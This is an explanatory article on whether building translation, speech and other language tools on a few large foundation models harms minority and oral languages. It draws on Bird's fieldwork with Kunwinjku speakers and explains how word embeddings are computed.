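# Cultural and sociolinguistic harms of building language technology on foundation models

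## What does it mean to build language technology on foundation models, and what harm is alleged?

Language technology is software that handles speech and writing, such as translation programs, speech recognition, search engines and chatbots. For decades engineers built each tool separately, for a single task and usually a single language. Now they build most of these tools by adapting a foundation model, a large model trained once on broad data and then reused for many tasks and languages. The most familiar kind is the large language model (LLM), which developers train to predict text, mostly in English and a few other major languages. Critics allege that building on such models damages other languages and their speakers' cultures.

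### From separate tools to shared models

Under the older approach, a system that answered questions about a document might use one model to split the text into words, another to parse the grammar and a third to work out who each pronoun referred to. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model", describes how a separate research community grew up around each task and designed its own software. A team starting on a new language had to find or label new examples for most of these steps.

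BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, reduced the amount of hand-labelled text needed to build language systems. Google trained it on unlabelled text to guess words blanked out of ordinary sentences, as in "I like ___ sprouts". Developers could then adapt the same model to tasks such as sentiment classification or question answering with a fairly small set of labelled examples. An adapted foundation model scored 91.6% on New York's eighth-grade science exam in 2019, up from 73.1% for the best system a year earlier. Speech recognition adopted the same approach, with models that train first on audio alone and then on recordings with transcripts.

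The approach also seemed promising for languages with too little text to train a large model of their own. Developers can train one model on many languages together (about 100 in the main examples of 2021) and hope for cross-lingual transfer, in which the model applies what it learned from text in one language to another. Bommasani and colleagues cite a Google translation model that improved most in the languages with the least data. They also had doubts, because multilingual models did better in languages that resembled those with the most data, and all the languages had to share the model's limited capacity.

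Developers today usually start by collecting text, much of it from the web, and filtering out what they judge to be junk. A program splits the remaining text into tokens, the units of text that the model takes in and produces, which are often parts of words. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector embedding. Training adjusts these numbers, along with the model's other numbers, until the model predicts text well. Developers then adapt the model to a particular job with further examples or written instructions, and evaluate it on test material.

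### Dependence on a few models

By 2021, Bommasani and colleagues observed, almost all the leading systems for processing language were adaptations of BERT or of a few similar models such as RoBERTa, BART and T5. They called this homogenisation and thought it gave leverage, because an improvement to the shared model can improve everything built on it, but was also a liability, because every adapted system may inherit the same flaws. Stanford CRFM's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a shorter piece from the same research centre, compares the shared model to public infrastructure, since work to reduce its biases benefits many systems and a fault in it spreads just as widely. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of concentration: reliance on a few models, on a few datasets and on a few organisations. These need not occur together, since a dozen rival companies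 could train a dozen models on much the same web pages.

In 2026 developers still depended on a few companies' models, at least among models that anyone can download, though the leading companies had changed and none had held the lead for long. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the base for 1% of new adaptations in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, Meta's Llama rose to 44% and fell back to 11%, while Google's Gemma held about 10%. The count excludes closed models and includes all kinds of adaptations, most of which may be unrelated to serving a particular language. Use is less concentrated than adaptation. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to various models, DeepSeek had 31.1% of open-model traffic in January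 2026 and Xiaomi had 27.2%.

Translation, long a specialist field, has moved in the same direction. At WMT, the field's annual competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used LLMs for all 23 translation directions. They prompted a model to produce and refine a series of candidate translations, then had LLMs compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner. The automatic judge described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), also an LLM, ranked strong general-purpose systems such as GPT 5.5 near the top. Its developers had no human scores to check it against, and they acknowledge that it may be more lenient towards translations that stay close to the structure of the source sentence and may penalise freer ones. Homogenisation has therefore reached evaluation as well, since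 the same kind of model now writes translations and helps judge them.

*Pearl-Chat* (2026) describes one exception. Its developers trained a model for Luganda, a major language of Uganda, from scratch on local text they had verified, and released it under an open licence. They report 98.5% accuracy on concord, the agreement between a noun's class and the words around it. Accuracy fell to 48.2% when they left out the first stage of training. A community can evidently do without the big shared models for some purposes if it has enough text to train on, but many languages lack that much text.

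### Which languages are at stake

The 2026 edition of Ethnologue, the standard reference catalogue, lists over 7,000 living languages and is the source for Our World in Data's *Living languages*. Damián Blasi, a researcher helping UNESCO compile a world atlas of languages, puts the number between 7,000 and 8,000 in SAPIENS, and reports that some linguists think a full count is impossible. One difficulty is that languages often can't be clearly separated from dialects, which are varieties particular to a region or social group. The distinction is often political, since people readily call a variety a language if it has its own schools and dictionaries.

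Writers on AI tend to use several labels for smaller languages as if they were interchangeable. *Translation and data ethics* (2026), for example, treats "minority" and "low-resource" as near-synonyms. The labels describe different things:

- A minority language is one whose speakers form a smaller or less powerful group within a state. It may have thousands of speakers or millions.
- An Indigenous language is the language of a people who lived in a territory before colonists or the present state arrived, as the Sámi did in northern Scandinavia.
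- An endangered language is one that is losing its speakers. The key test, according to Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages*, is whether parents still pass it on to their children.
- An under-served language is one for which little usable technology exists. This is what engineers usually mean by "low-resource".

The number of people who speak a language is an imperfect guide to whether it is endangered or well served by technology. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) found that the number of native speakers predicts endangerment better than anything else they measured, but with exceptions. Neko and Mato, two Papuan languages, are not endangered although each has only hundreds of speakers, while Domari is endangered despite having over a quarter of a million. Bommasani and colleagues report that Fula,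 a West African language, has more than 65 million speakers, yet in 2021 researchers had almost no resources for building Fula tools.

Many languages also have little or no written tradition. The linguist and computer scientist Steven Bird distinguishes institutional languages, which have a written standard used in schools and government, from oral vernaculars, which people mainly speak. Technology built from text has very little material to use in an oral vernacular, even if the language is thriving.

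### Why communities stop using a language

Estimates of the share of languages that are endangered range from 37% in Bromham and colleagues' dataset to 44% in *Translation and data ethics*, which gives a figure for 2025. Most of these languages were already endangered before chatbots were widely known. A language can disappear while its community survives if the community gradually switches to another language, a process called language shift.

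Languages have been lost partly through force, and Bromham and colleagues mention massacres of Indigenous populations, punishment for speaking a language and the removal of children from their parents. National Geographic's *The Race to Save the World's Disappearing Languages* (2018) reported that open persecution is now rarer than slower pressures, with urbanisation and climate change pushing rural and coastal communities to move and assimilate to the language of the place where they settle. Several causes can affect the same language. Two elderly speakers of Gottscheerish, a Germanic language from what is now Slovenia, told the magazine that they had spoken it at home but German at school and in church. Then Italy annexed the area in 1941, and its residents ended up in resettlement camps.

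Bromham and colleagues looked for causes of language endangerment that operate everywhere by comparing 6,511 spoken languages on 51 variables, from speaker numbers to rainfall. They corrected for the fact that neighbouring and related languages tend to fare similarly. Two of their results bear directly on technology. First, contact with other languages was not in itself associated with endangerment. Languages that bordered many others were on average safer, perhaps because people there are used to speaking several languages without giving up their own. Second, denser roads and more years of schooling were both associated with greater endangerment. Bromham and colleagues suggest that roads bring in commerce and central government and take people away to towns, while schools often teach only in the dominant language. Laws providing for minority-language education made no detectable difference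 worldwide, which they attribute partly to states carrying them out unevenly.

These are correlations, many of them based on national averages, and the best model explained 34% of the variation in endangerment. None of the 51 variables measures digital technology, so the study can't show whether it contributes to endangerment. The study does provide a baseline. The authors project that, without intervention, at least 1,500 languages will lose their last native speakers by the end of the century. To show that AI makes matters worse, researchers would have to find an effect beyond that baseline and separate it from the effects of schools and roads.

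*LIMBA* (2024), a proposal for building tools for small languages, names the dominance of AI models trained on large languages as one reason minority languages face a growing risk of extinction. Its trial with Sardinian tests the tools but not this claim. *Mother Language Day*, an article on the Sámi languages from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), takes a more modest view of how much technology can help or harm. It welcomes digital tools that connect scattered learners, but warns that being visible online will not replace teachers, classes and places where it is safe to speak.

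### Three charges

The case against foundation models goes beyond the fear of extinction. In February 2025, UNESCO hosted the Language Technologies for All (LT4All) conference in Paris, whose stated focus was community empowerment (CNR, *2nd International Conference on Language Technologies for All (LT4All 2025)*). *AI Thinking as a Meaning-Centered Framework* (Quesada, 2025), a conference paper by a computer scientist at the University of Seville, presents the case against these models as three risks.

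The first alleged harm is that languages become computational artifacts. Quesada argues that when developers turn a language into data, they risk separating it from the cultural setting and community knowledge that give it meaning, which would undermine its role in passing on a culture. For instance, the name of a medicinal plant may enter a dataset without the person who could point out the plant, or who decides which learners are ready to hear about its use. Dictionaries and sound archives also separate words from speakers, so the case against foundation models depends largely on what they add to this older problem.

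Quesada's second charge is that vector embeddings, which developers derive from patterns in how words occur together, reduce meaning to "purely statistical correlations". This is partly a factual claim about what information embeddings contain, which researchers can test, and partly a philosophical claim about what meaning is, which measuring a model can't settle alone.

The third charge is that dependence on a few models creates a single point of failure. Quesada quotes the passage on homogenisation from Bommasani and colleagues, who were worried that flaws in a shared model would pass into the applications built on it. Quesada makes the much larger claim that there is a single point of failure "for cultural and linguistic preservation". That would hold only if the survival of languages came to depend on the models, and research on language shift suggests that survival depends mostly on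 families, schools and livelihoods. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that speakers have no better alternative if every translator and speech recogniser available for their language derives from one model that handles it badly.

Quesada supports these claims with citations and reports no experiments or fieldwork. Much of the paper outlines a remedy, a five-layer system in which communities would control how the technology represents their knowledge. Quesada calls the paper as a whole an "exploratory intervention" and does not want to do away with foundation models. By itself, the paper is weak evidence of harm. It is more useful as a list of claims that people who have worked with speakers or tested models would have to check.

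### Cultural and sociolinguistic harm

The allegations conflate two kinds of harm that require different evidence. Cultural harm is the loss of knowledge, concepts, or a community's authority over what its words mean and who may use its stories. Sociolinguistic harm occurs when a language loses status, its varieties disappear, or its speakers switch to another language.

A language and its speakers can be harmed separately. If a company turned a community's recordings into a popular voice assistant, the language might gain prestige and even learners, while the elders would lose control of material they never meant for strangers. *Translation and data ethics* points out that not all communities want outside firms to turn their data into a commodity, and that objection would still apply if the number of speakers grew.

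*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes the reverse case. People who normally mix languages may keep to whichever one a tool handles best, and lose some of their ways of expressing emotion. One of their languages has then lost a use, even though nobody has taken any knowledge from them. This harm is also easy to miss, because users who switch to English may never report that the tool failed in their own language, and its developers may go on believing that it works.

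## What is lost when a spoken language becomes a dataset?

Quesada's first charge is that turning a language into data separates it from the setting that gives it meaning. Evidence for this needs to come from people who have tried to do it. The most detailed account comes from Arnhem Land, in the far north of Australia, where about 2,000 Aboriginal people speak Kunwinjku. Steven Bird arrived in 2016 hoping to collect a million words of transcribed Kunwinjku speech, then build speech recognition, machine translation and the other usual tools. *Centering the Speech Community* (Bird and Yibarbuk, 2024) describes how he gave up this plan. His co-author, Dean Yibarbuk, is a senior elder who speaks 16 languages and chaired the boards of the local school and of the ranger program, which manages the land.

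Few people wanted to record stories for Bird, and he waited for speakers who didn't come. When he raised language technology with elders, they changed the subject or politely drifted away. Over the following years, he and Yibarbuk ran six two-week workshops on language and technology. Participants liked discussing what words meant but soon tired of transcribing, and nobody expressed a need for machine translation.

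People did want newcomers to learn how to behave, beginning with kinship. Yibarbuk explains that in his community it is rude for outsiders to call him Dean. They should use his "skin name", which marks his place in the kinship system, or a word for how they are related to him. Bird, whom a local elder had adopted as a son, needed most of a year to learn these words. He built an app that paired them with portrait photos, but found it too uncomfortable to photograph someone he had just met. A year later, he and Yibarbuk thought of using selfies, because a kin term depends on both people and a selfie shows them both. A dataset can list the kin terms, but the right one depends on who is speaking to whom.

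### A word for "work"

Even an ordinary-looking word can go wrong in translation. In *Must NLP be Extractive?*, an essay on natural language processing (the field that builds software for language), Bird (2024) recalls an exchange at Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people, with his main language teacher there, a ranger named Kamarrang Stuart Guymala. When Bird tried to coax Guymala away from his duties by inviting him, in Kunwinjku, to come and do "language work", the rangers burst out laughing.

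Bird had used *durkmiri* for "work". The word refers to ceremonial labour that honours ancestors and comes with obligations to kin, and it derives from the job of clearing grass and plants from a ceremony ground. It also covers other physical labour, but not sitting at a desk. Bird and Guymala spent their sessions drawing in notebooks and drinking tea, which the rangers regarded as time off. Guymala's brother then acted out a white man's working day by looking at an imaginary watch, rushing to a spot ten metres away, sitting for a moment and rushing off again.

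A dataset that paired *durkmiri* with "work" would be right for some sentences and wrong for this one. The word has no single English equivalent, but a good dictionary entry could explain the difference, as Bird does in a few lines. He discovered his mistake only because people who knew the word were there and laughed.

The Kunwinjku word for language, *kunwok*, raises a similar problem. It covers speech and stories, along with the knowledge and land that go with them. *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) reports that when Bird asked two friends about their hopes for *kunwok*, they talked about passing on knowledge to children.

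### Recording walks around the settlement

Bird found a better way to record people when he noticed that residents always showed visitors around, partly to keep them from straying onto sacred sites. He asked Guymala for a tour. Guymala objected that Bird already knew the place, but agreed to pretend. Then they swapped roles. Bird gave the tour in English and recorded it on Guymala's phone. Guymala wanted to be able to guide visitors in Australian English, which has more prestige than the Aboriginal English he would normally use.

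Bird recorded eight people, seven men and one woman, aged from their twenties to their sixties. He led each of them along the same route, with 18 stops that included the open-air school, a pandanus grove, a spring, the solar panels and the grave of the settlement's founder. At each stop he asked what something was, and the guide explained its purpose or history or, for a plant, its uses and season. The tours lasted between 6 and 24 minutes and totalled 1 hour, 40 minutes and 53 seconds of audio. Yibarbuk had approved the route to ensure that it avoided secret and sacred places. Bird asked the guides not to disclose secret knowledge, paid them the standard rate for cultural work and kept the recordings private, for use only in the community.

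Bird says that everyone enjoyed this and that people who used to stay away were now eager to take part. Many of them liked that it involved no writing. A new spelling standard for Kunwinjku had made people afraid to write, because they now knew there was a correct way to spell and that they hadn't learned it.

Bird considers the recordings meaningful only at the places where the guides were speaking, and he counts this as a strength because newcomers who can't follow have to ask a resident. He slightly overstates how much the recordings depend on place. Bird and Yibarbuk photographed each stop so that a picture could replace a translation. One guide, talking about baskets in the pandanus grove, also used what looks like a form of *durkmiri*, and a linguist far away could learn something about the word from that sentence. But a distant listener would miss much of the teaching, which depended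 on guides seeing what Bird was looking at and explaining further when he seemed confused.

### What each step takes away

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, partly from recordings it paid native speakers to make. The speakers answered questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances. The project took more care than most, so it gives a fair idea of what is lost even when the work is done well.

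The first losses come with recording, because a microphone doesn't pick up gestures or whatever the speaker is pointing at. Under Meta's rules, inspectors treated a second voice or singing in the background as a critical error, and speakers had to leave out personally identifying information. Such rules give developers cleaner audio and protect people's privacy, but at Kabulwarnamyo each guide began by stating his or her clan and country, and speaking properly means knowing how one is related to the listener. Bird steered the tours away from other residents to avoid recording speech that nobody had offered him, so his recordings contain little of the talk that normally goes on around a guide.

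Transcription removes the speaker's voice, and with it the intonation that can show whether a remark is sincere or ironic, though Meta's transcribers did tag laughter and hesitation. Some speakers did not transcribe their own recordings because they were uncomfortable with writing or had no suitable device. Sometimes a typist prepared the transcript on site, and sometimes someone elsewhere typed up handwritten notes. Bird (2022) doubts that complete transcripts are the right goal. *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* reports that when people in Arnhem Land "transcribe" a recording, they write just enough to be able to tell the story again. Meta's rules, however, treated an incomplete or summarised transcript as a critical error.

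Next, software cuts the material into short pieces. Keren and colleagues split transcripts into segments of under 200 characters and matched each to its stretch of audio. If the splitting program hadn't been trained on a language and the transcriber hadn't marked the sentences, the program cut the transcript by length, even mid-sentence. A clip from one of Bird's tours might then contain the uses of a plant but not its name, which the guide had given a moment earlier.

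Each recording also needs a language code, usually from an international list that gives every recognised language three letters. The single code for Kunwinjku would hide that Guymala is one of the last speakers of the Kundedjnjenghmi dialect, and that the guides mixed Kunwinjku with English to help Bird follow. Codes can also be wrong. When Meta had a second contractor check small samples from 206 languages, the contractor found wrong codes in 20 of them.

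Restrictions on who may hear a recording are easy to lose at any stage, because anyone with a copy of the file can play it. Bird's guides knew him and knew who would listen, and they could decide what to leave out. Meta published its commissioned recordings for anyone to download, which raises questions of consent and ownership beyond the loss of context.

Good documentation can keep much of this. A careful collector can note who was speaking to whom, film gestures, record the location, leave long recordings whole, label mixed speech as mixed and state who may listen. Keren and colleagues added finer codes for varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland. For Ladin, spoken in northern Italy, they used names that speakers supported. Bird suggests adding photographs and GPS coordinates to the tours. He also transcribed all of them in the standard spelling, after repeating difficult passages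 aloud until Guymala was satisfied with his version. Writing evidently helped him learn, even though he had stopped asking other people to do it. But notes can't preserve the exchange itself, in which an elder decides what a particular listener is ready to hear.

### From one settlement to 6,500 languages

Bird divides the world's languages into about 500 institutional languages and about 6,500 oral vernaculars, and concludes that engineers should stop treating the second group as poorer versions of the first. Bird and Yibarbuk cite Ethnologue's figures for this division: 490 institutional languages, 5,241 oral languages that children still learn and 1,437 that they no longer learn. Languages used in schooling have a median of 277,000 speakers, compared with 12,900 for oral languages in vigorous everyday use.

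Bird thinks engineers have misunderstood what a language is. Until the 1990s they mostly treated it as a code, with a vocabulary and rules of grammar. Since then they have treated it as data, meaning sequences of words or sounds in which a program can find patterns, and LLMs belong to this tradition. Bird wants them to treat language as a social practice, something that particular people do together in a particular place. An engineer would then find out what people use each of their languages for before asking how much text exists.

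Bird lists ten assumptions behind the drive to bring language technology to everyone, and disputes them all. Several concern writing, such as that every language has a standard spelling or would benefit from one, and that everybody wants to read and write their vernacular. Others are that people use one language for everything and don't mix languages, that technology must imitate human conversation, and that it can reach many languages only if one solution fits all of them. The last is that enough processing of words and sentences will eventually reveal their meaning. The fieldwork is good evidence against some of these assumptions. People in Arnhem Land use several languages for different purposes, and the new spelling standard made some of them reluctant to write. But the fieldwork can't show whether a machine could learn meaning from text, because Bird never tested that.

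Bird proposes aiming translation and speech recognition at contact languages, which communities already use with outsiders. For example, a machine could translate an emergency message from French into English, somebody local could put it into spoken Aboriginal English, and multilingual residents could pass it on in the vernaculars. People are better suited to these last steps because they can change a message that makes no sense locally. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Australian government's advice reached the Yolŋu, another people of Arnhem Land, as an instruction to stand apart from each other, which was of little use in overcrowded houses. Telling people to stay in their family groups would have worked better, but a better translation of the original sentence would not have produced that advice. Bird thinks translation software for vernaculars may still work between neighbouring languages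 whose speakers share a way of life and therefore many concepts.

### Do other communities want the same?

Reviewers of Bird and Yibarbuk's work objected that the findings might not apply elsewhere. Bird and Yibarbuk reply that they were looking for the best explanation of what happened in one place, and that researchers elsewhere can still start from the speech community even if the details differ. For Irish, they suggest, this would mean distinguishing people who grow up speaking the language from English speakers who learn it later, often in writing. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show what the speakers of 6,500 languages want, and Bird would be making a one-size-fits-all claim of his own if he said it did.

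Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Bird quotes Roland Kuhn, a researcher in Canada, who found that of the Indigenous communities his team had spoken with, only the Inuit showed much interest in machine translation. *Not always about you* (2022) reports that many Indigenous communities care most about documenting, teaching and reclaiming their languages. It adds that written records are extremely useful where no fluent speakers remain, because some communities are relearning their languages from them. Even a record that has lost most of its context is far more useful to those learners than no record at all.

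Other speakers do want the technology. In a survey for *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023), respondents expected translation software to help children learn Popti', a Mayan language, and to raise the status of Indigenous languages, although one thought it would be useful only for vocabulary and short phrases. *How can NLP Help Revitalize Endangered Languages?* (2022) keeps automatic transcription as a goal for Cherokee, which has had its own script for two centuries, but accepts that speakers of oral languages may prefer to go straight to translation. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a Meta project on machine translation, quotes an Igbo speaker who hoped that better translation would lead people to produce more cultural knowledge in Igbo. The Igbo example is limited evidence against Bird, because Igbo is a major written language of Nigeria and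 he does not object to such tools for institutional languages.

A more serious problem for Bird's argument is that what suits a language with 2,000 speakers may not suit Fula, which has tens of millions, some of whom may have no neighbour to interpret a website or a government form. His approach is also slow, and several years of living alongside people produced less than two hours of guided tours. He accepts that the approach gives up reproducibility and scale, and that the tours aren't useful elsewhere. The tours mainly helped an outsider to learn, but the elders' stated worry is that young people aren't acquiring a full Kunwinjku vocabulary. Bird and Yibarbuk have begun to explore whether teaching newcomers also encourages people to teach the young, but this benefit is not yet established.

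Contact languages are also hard to support. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) finds that they share many of the difficulties of vernaculars: they are stigmatized, mostly spoken rather than written, and spelled inconsistently. Nigerian Pidgin has over 100 million speakers, yet language technology still serves it poorly. Supporting contact languages, as Bird proposes, would help a great many people, but it would take new work on speech and dialects because tools built for standard English are inadequate.

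### Replies from people who build the tools

Keren and colleagues cite Bird's warning about outsiders who take language data and return little. They answer that leaving a language without technology is not neutral, because its oral archives stay unsearchable and its younger speakers may turn to languages that have digital tools. The point about archives is hard to dispute. The point about younger speakers is plausible, but they support it with a citation and no new measurements. Bird had complained in 2020 that his field never systematically checks whether its technology improves a language's chances of survival, and Keren and colleagues don't check this either. Meta's system accepts only languages with an established way of writing. It covers Kriol, an English-based contact language of northern Australia, but not Kunwinjku, which is roughly the choice Bird would have recommended for that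 region.

A project with speakers of Gondi, a mainly oral language of central India, offers the most direct response. *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (2022) concedes that its tools fall short of Bird's standard, because none of them reached large-scale or lasting use. It still argues that translating digital content would give Gondi new functions, and that an oral language tends to die out unless people can use it outside everyday surroundings. That last claim is doubtful as a general rule, because Ethnologue's figures include 1,963 oral languages in vigorous use, most of which have presumably survived without such projects.

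Some engineers now try to build language technology without text. *Breaking the Barriers of Text-Hungry and Audio-Deficient AI* (2025) argues that models can learn from raw audio, so oral languages appear short of data only when developers insist on text. *Speech-to-Speech Translation For A Real-world Unwritten Language* (2022) describes systems that translate between spoken English and Taiwanese Hokkien, which has millions of speakers but no writing system that most of them use. Such systems provide the direct support that Bird's proposal would leave out, and they avoid imposing writing on people, which he objects to. They do less to address the loss of context, and the developers of the Hokkien systems removed differences between speakers' voices that they considered non-linguistic.

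Attempts to model oral knowledge, as opposed to oral language, show that losses can occur before any model is involved. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, asked two chat models for 54 short pieces in three Indian traditions. One was the epic of Pabuji, which performer-priests in Rajasthan sing beside a painted scroll. On average the models' versions resembled their own tradition more than the other two, but they also resembled each other, which Rathore interprets as partial blending. Requests in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali scored much worse than requests in English, but this result is weak because the comparison texts were in English and the score may have dropped simply because the languages differed. For Pabuji, the "authentic" reference was 11 translated passages. These lacked the song and the scroll, and Rathore had also removed the scholarly annotation that might have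 explained them.

*Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) describes two applications that keep more of the original speech. Both are for rural speech in Kannada, a language of southern India. One searches a village radio project's recordings by keyword, using approximate matching to cope with dialect and transcription errors. The other answers questions about growing sandalwood and lets users play the audio behind each answer, in the farmer's own words. A summary may still flatten what the farmer meant, but a listener can check it against the recording. The paper gives no figures on how many villagers use either application. Kannada is also the official language of an Indian state and has its own script, so the method remains unproven for languages that people hardly ever write.

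## Do vector embeddings reduce meaning to statistical correlation?

Quesada's second charge is that vector embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, reduce meaning to "purely statistical correlations". The phrase combines three claims. The first, that models learn from statistical patterns in text, is true. The second, that they learn only which words tend to occur together, was roughly true of the programs of the early 2010s but is false of current models. The third, that patterns of this kind could never amount to meaning, is still disputed, and whether one accepts it depends on what one thinks a word has to do to mean something.

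### The company words keep

Embeddings go back to an idea from the 1950s. The American linguist Zellig Harris noticed that *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur among nearly the same words, while *lawyer* shares only some of them. He concluded that differences in surrounding words roughly match differences in meaning. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis, and distributional semantics uses it to infer what words mean. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near garlic, rice and salty sauces, as *spinach* and *chard* also are, will guess that it is a leafy green.

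Engineers usually credit Harris and the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) went back to both men's work and found two quite different theories. Harris wanted to describe patterns within language without bringing in history or social life. Firth had worked for the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski and took from him the idea of a "context of situation", which includes the people present, what they say and do, the objects around them and the effects of their words. One of Firth's students used this approach to study buying and selling at markets in Libya, relating what people said to their trade, class and home region.

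Firth's famous line concerned only collocation, the tendency of certain words to occur together, which he considered one kind of meaning among several. He even recommended adding pictures to definitions, as Bird and Yibarbuk later did with their photographs of Kabulwarnamyo. Brunila and LaViolette conclude that the field quotes Firth but follows Harris. By Firth's standard, Quesada has a point, because a vector derived from text alone captures only one kind of meaning. But Firth would have objected to how little engineers count as context. He did not object to looking for regularities, and his students wrote freely of "correlation" between what people say and the situation they say it in.

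### Turning company into numbers

The simplest way to apply the idea is to count. A program goes through a text and notes, for each word, which other words occur within, say, four places on either side. Raw counts give too much weight to words like *the*, which occur near everything, so engineers often compare each count with what chance would produce. A common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

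PMI(w, c) = log2 [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

P(w) is the share of word-context pairs that contain the word w, P(c) is the share that contain the context word c, and P(w, c) is the share that contain both. Suppose a text yields 10,000 pairs, of which 100 contain the word, 200 contain the context word and 20 contain both. If the two were independent, we would expect them to occur together in 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 pairs. They occur together ten times as often, so their PMI is log2(10), or about 3.3. A PMI of zero would mean that they occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI that they do so less often.

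Singh (2024) warns in the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing* that PMI is hard to estimate when counts are low. This is a particular problem for small languages. If the word in the example had occurred only 5 times, the expected number of co-occurrences by chance would be 0.1. Finding none would not be evidence of anything, while a single co-occurrence, perhaps in one storyteller's unusual sentence, would produce the same PMI of 3.3 as the twenty co-occurrences did.

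A word's counts or scores for all the context words, written in a row, form its vector. To compare two words, a program calculates the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths stops frequent words from looking similar to everything. When the vectors contain counts, the cosine runs from 0, for words that share no contexts, to 1, for words that have the same contexts in the same proportions. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia for the contexts *pie*, *data* and *computer*. With these counts, *information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*.

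The same arithmetic works for *durkmiri*, the Kunwinjku word for ceremonial and other physical labour, which Bird used for desk work. The counts below are invented and assume that someone has already matched the context words of the two languages.

| | office | pay | ceremony | kin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *work* | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| *durkmiri* | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The dot product is (8 × 0) + (9 × 1) + (0 × 7) + (1 × 8) = 17. The lengths are √146, about 12.1, and √114, about 10.7. The cosine is 17 / (12.1 × 10.7), or about 0.13. A program using these counts would not treat the two words as synonyms, and the counts contain more information than Bird had when the rangers laughed at him.

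Now suppose the only written Kunwinjku a developer could find was a set of job notices translated from English, and the counts for *durkmiri* were 7, 8, 1 and 1. Its cosine with *work* would be above 0.99. Vectors can keep two meanings apart if the difference shows up in the text. In a language that people mainly speak, outsiders may have written or commissioned much of the existing text.

### From counting to predicting

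Word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, replaced counting with guessing. It starts by giving every word a random vector, usually of a few hundred numbers. When it reaches the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", it estimates the probability that *jam* really does occur near *apricot* by taking the dot product of their vectors and squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1:

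P = 1 / (1 + e^(−apricot · jam))

A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a dot product of 2 gives 0.88. Since *jam* is a real neighbour of *apricot*, the program adjusts both vectors to raise their dot product. It also picks a few words at random, such as *aardvark*, and adjusts the vectors to lower their dot products with *apricot*. The worse the guess, the larger the adjustment. By the end of training, words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. The developer keeps these vectors and no longer needs the guesses.

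The developer's choices affect what kind of similarity the vectors capture. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment by Levy and Goldberg with *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books. When word2vec used a context of two words on either side, the nearest words were the names of other fictional schools, but with five words on either side they were *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*, two of the books' characters.

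Levy and Goldberg also showed that word2vec in effect compresses a table of PMI scores. For programs of this kind, "statistical correlation" is close to a literal description. "Purely" is less clearly accurate, because comparing two words' vectors draws on everything each word occurs with. *Car* and *automobile* can have similar vectors even if they never appear in the same sentence.

### Is it only correlation between pairs of words?

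Word2vec gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Lake and Murphy, in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, point out that "The angry dog bit a sleeping snake" and "A sleeping dog bit the angry snake" contain the same words, so adding up each sentence's word vectors gives the same result for both.

LLMs also start with one fixed vector per token, but they add information about word order and then repeatedly revise each vector based on the others. A mechanism called attention calculates how much weight each of the other available tokens should have in revising a given token's vector. In "She swims toward the bank", the vector for *bank* shifts towards rivers and away from money. The sociologist Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, cites Ethayarajh's finding that, on average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the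 variation among a word's vectors in different sentences.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for organised meaning in the token vectors of Google's Gemma 3 models. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then calculated how far 301 English words lay in each direction. The results correlated with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States at between 0.3 and 0.7. Three dimensions captured between 40% and 55% of the variation across all 28 scales, and they resembled the three that psychologists have found in human ratings since the 1950s: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

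A model may not use a pattern that researchers find in it, so Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether changing the vectors changed the model's answers. When they moved the vector for *winter* towards *beautiful*, the model became more likely to describe winter as kind. In general, moving a vector along one scale changed the model's answers on another scale more when the two directions were more closely aligned. This is good evidence that the vectors form a system that affects what the model writes. However, the evidence covers only English words and American associations. The researchers also had to drop 59 of the survey's 360 words because the models did not store them as single tokens, and *durkmiri* would probably have been excluded for the same reason.

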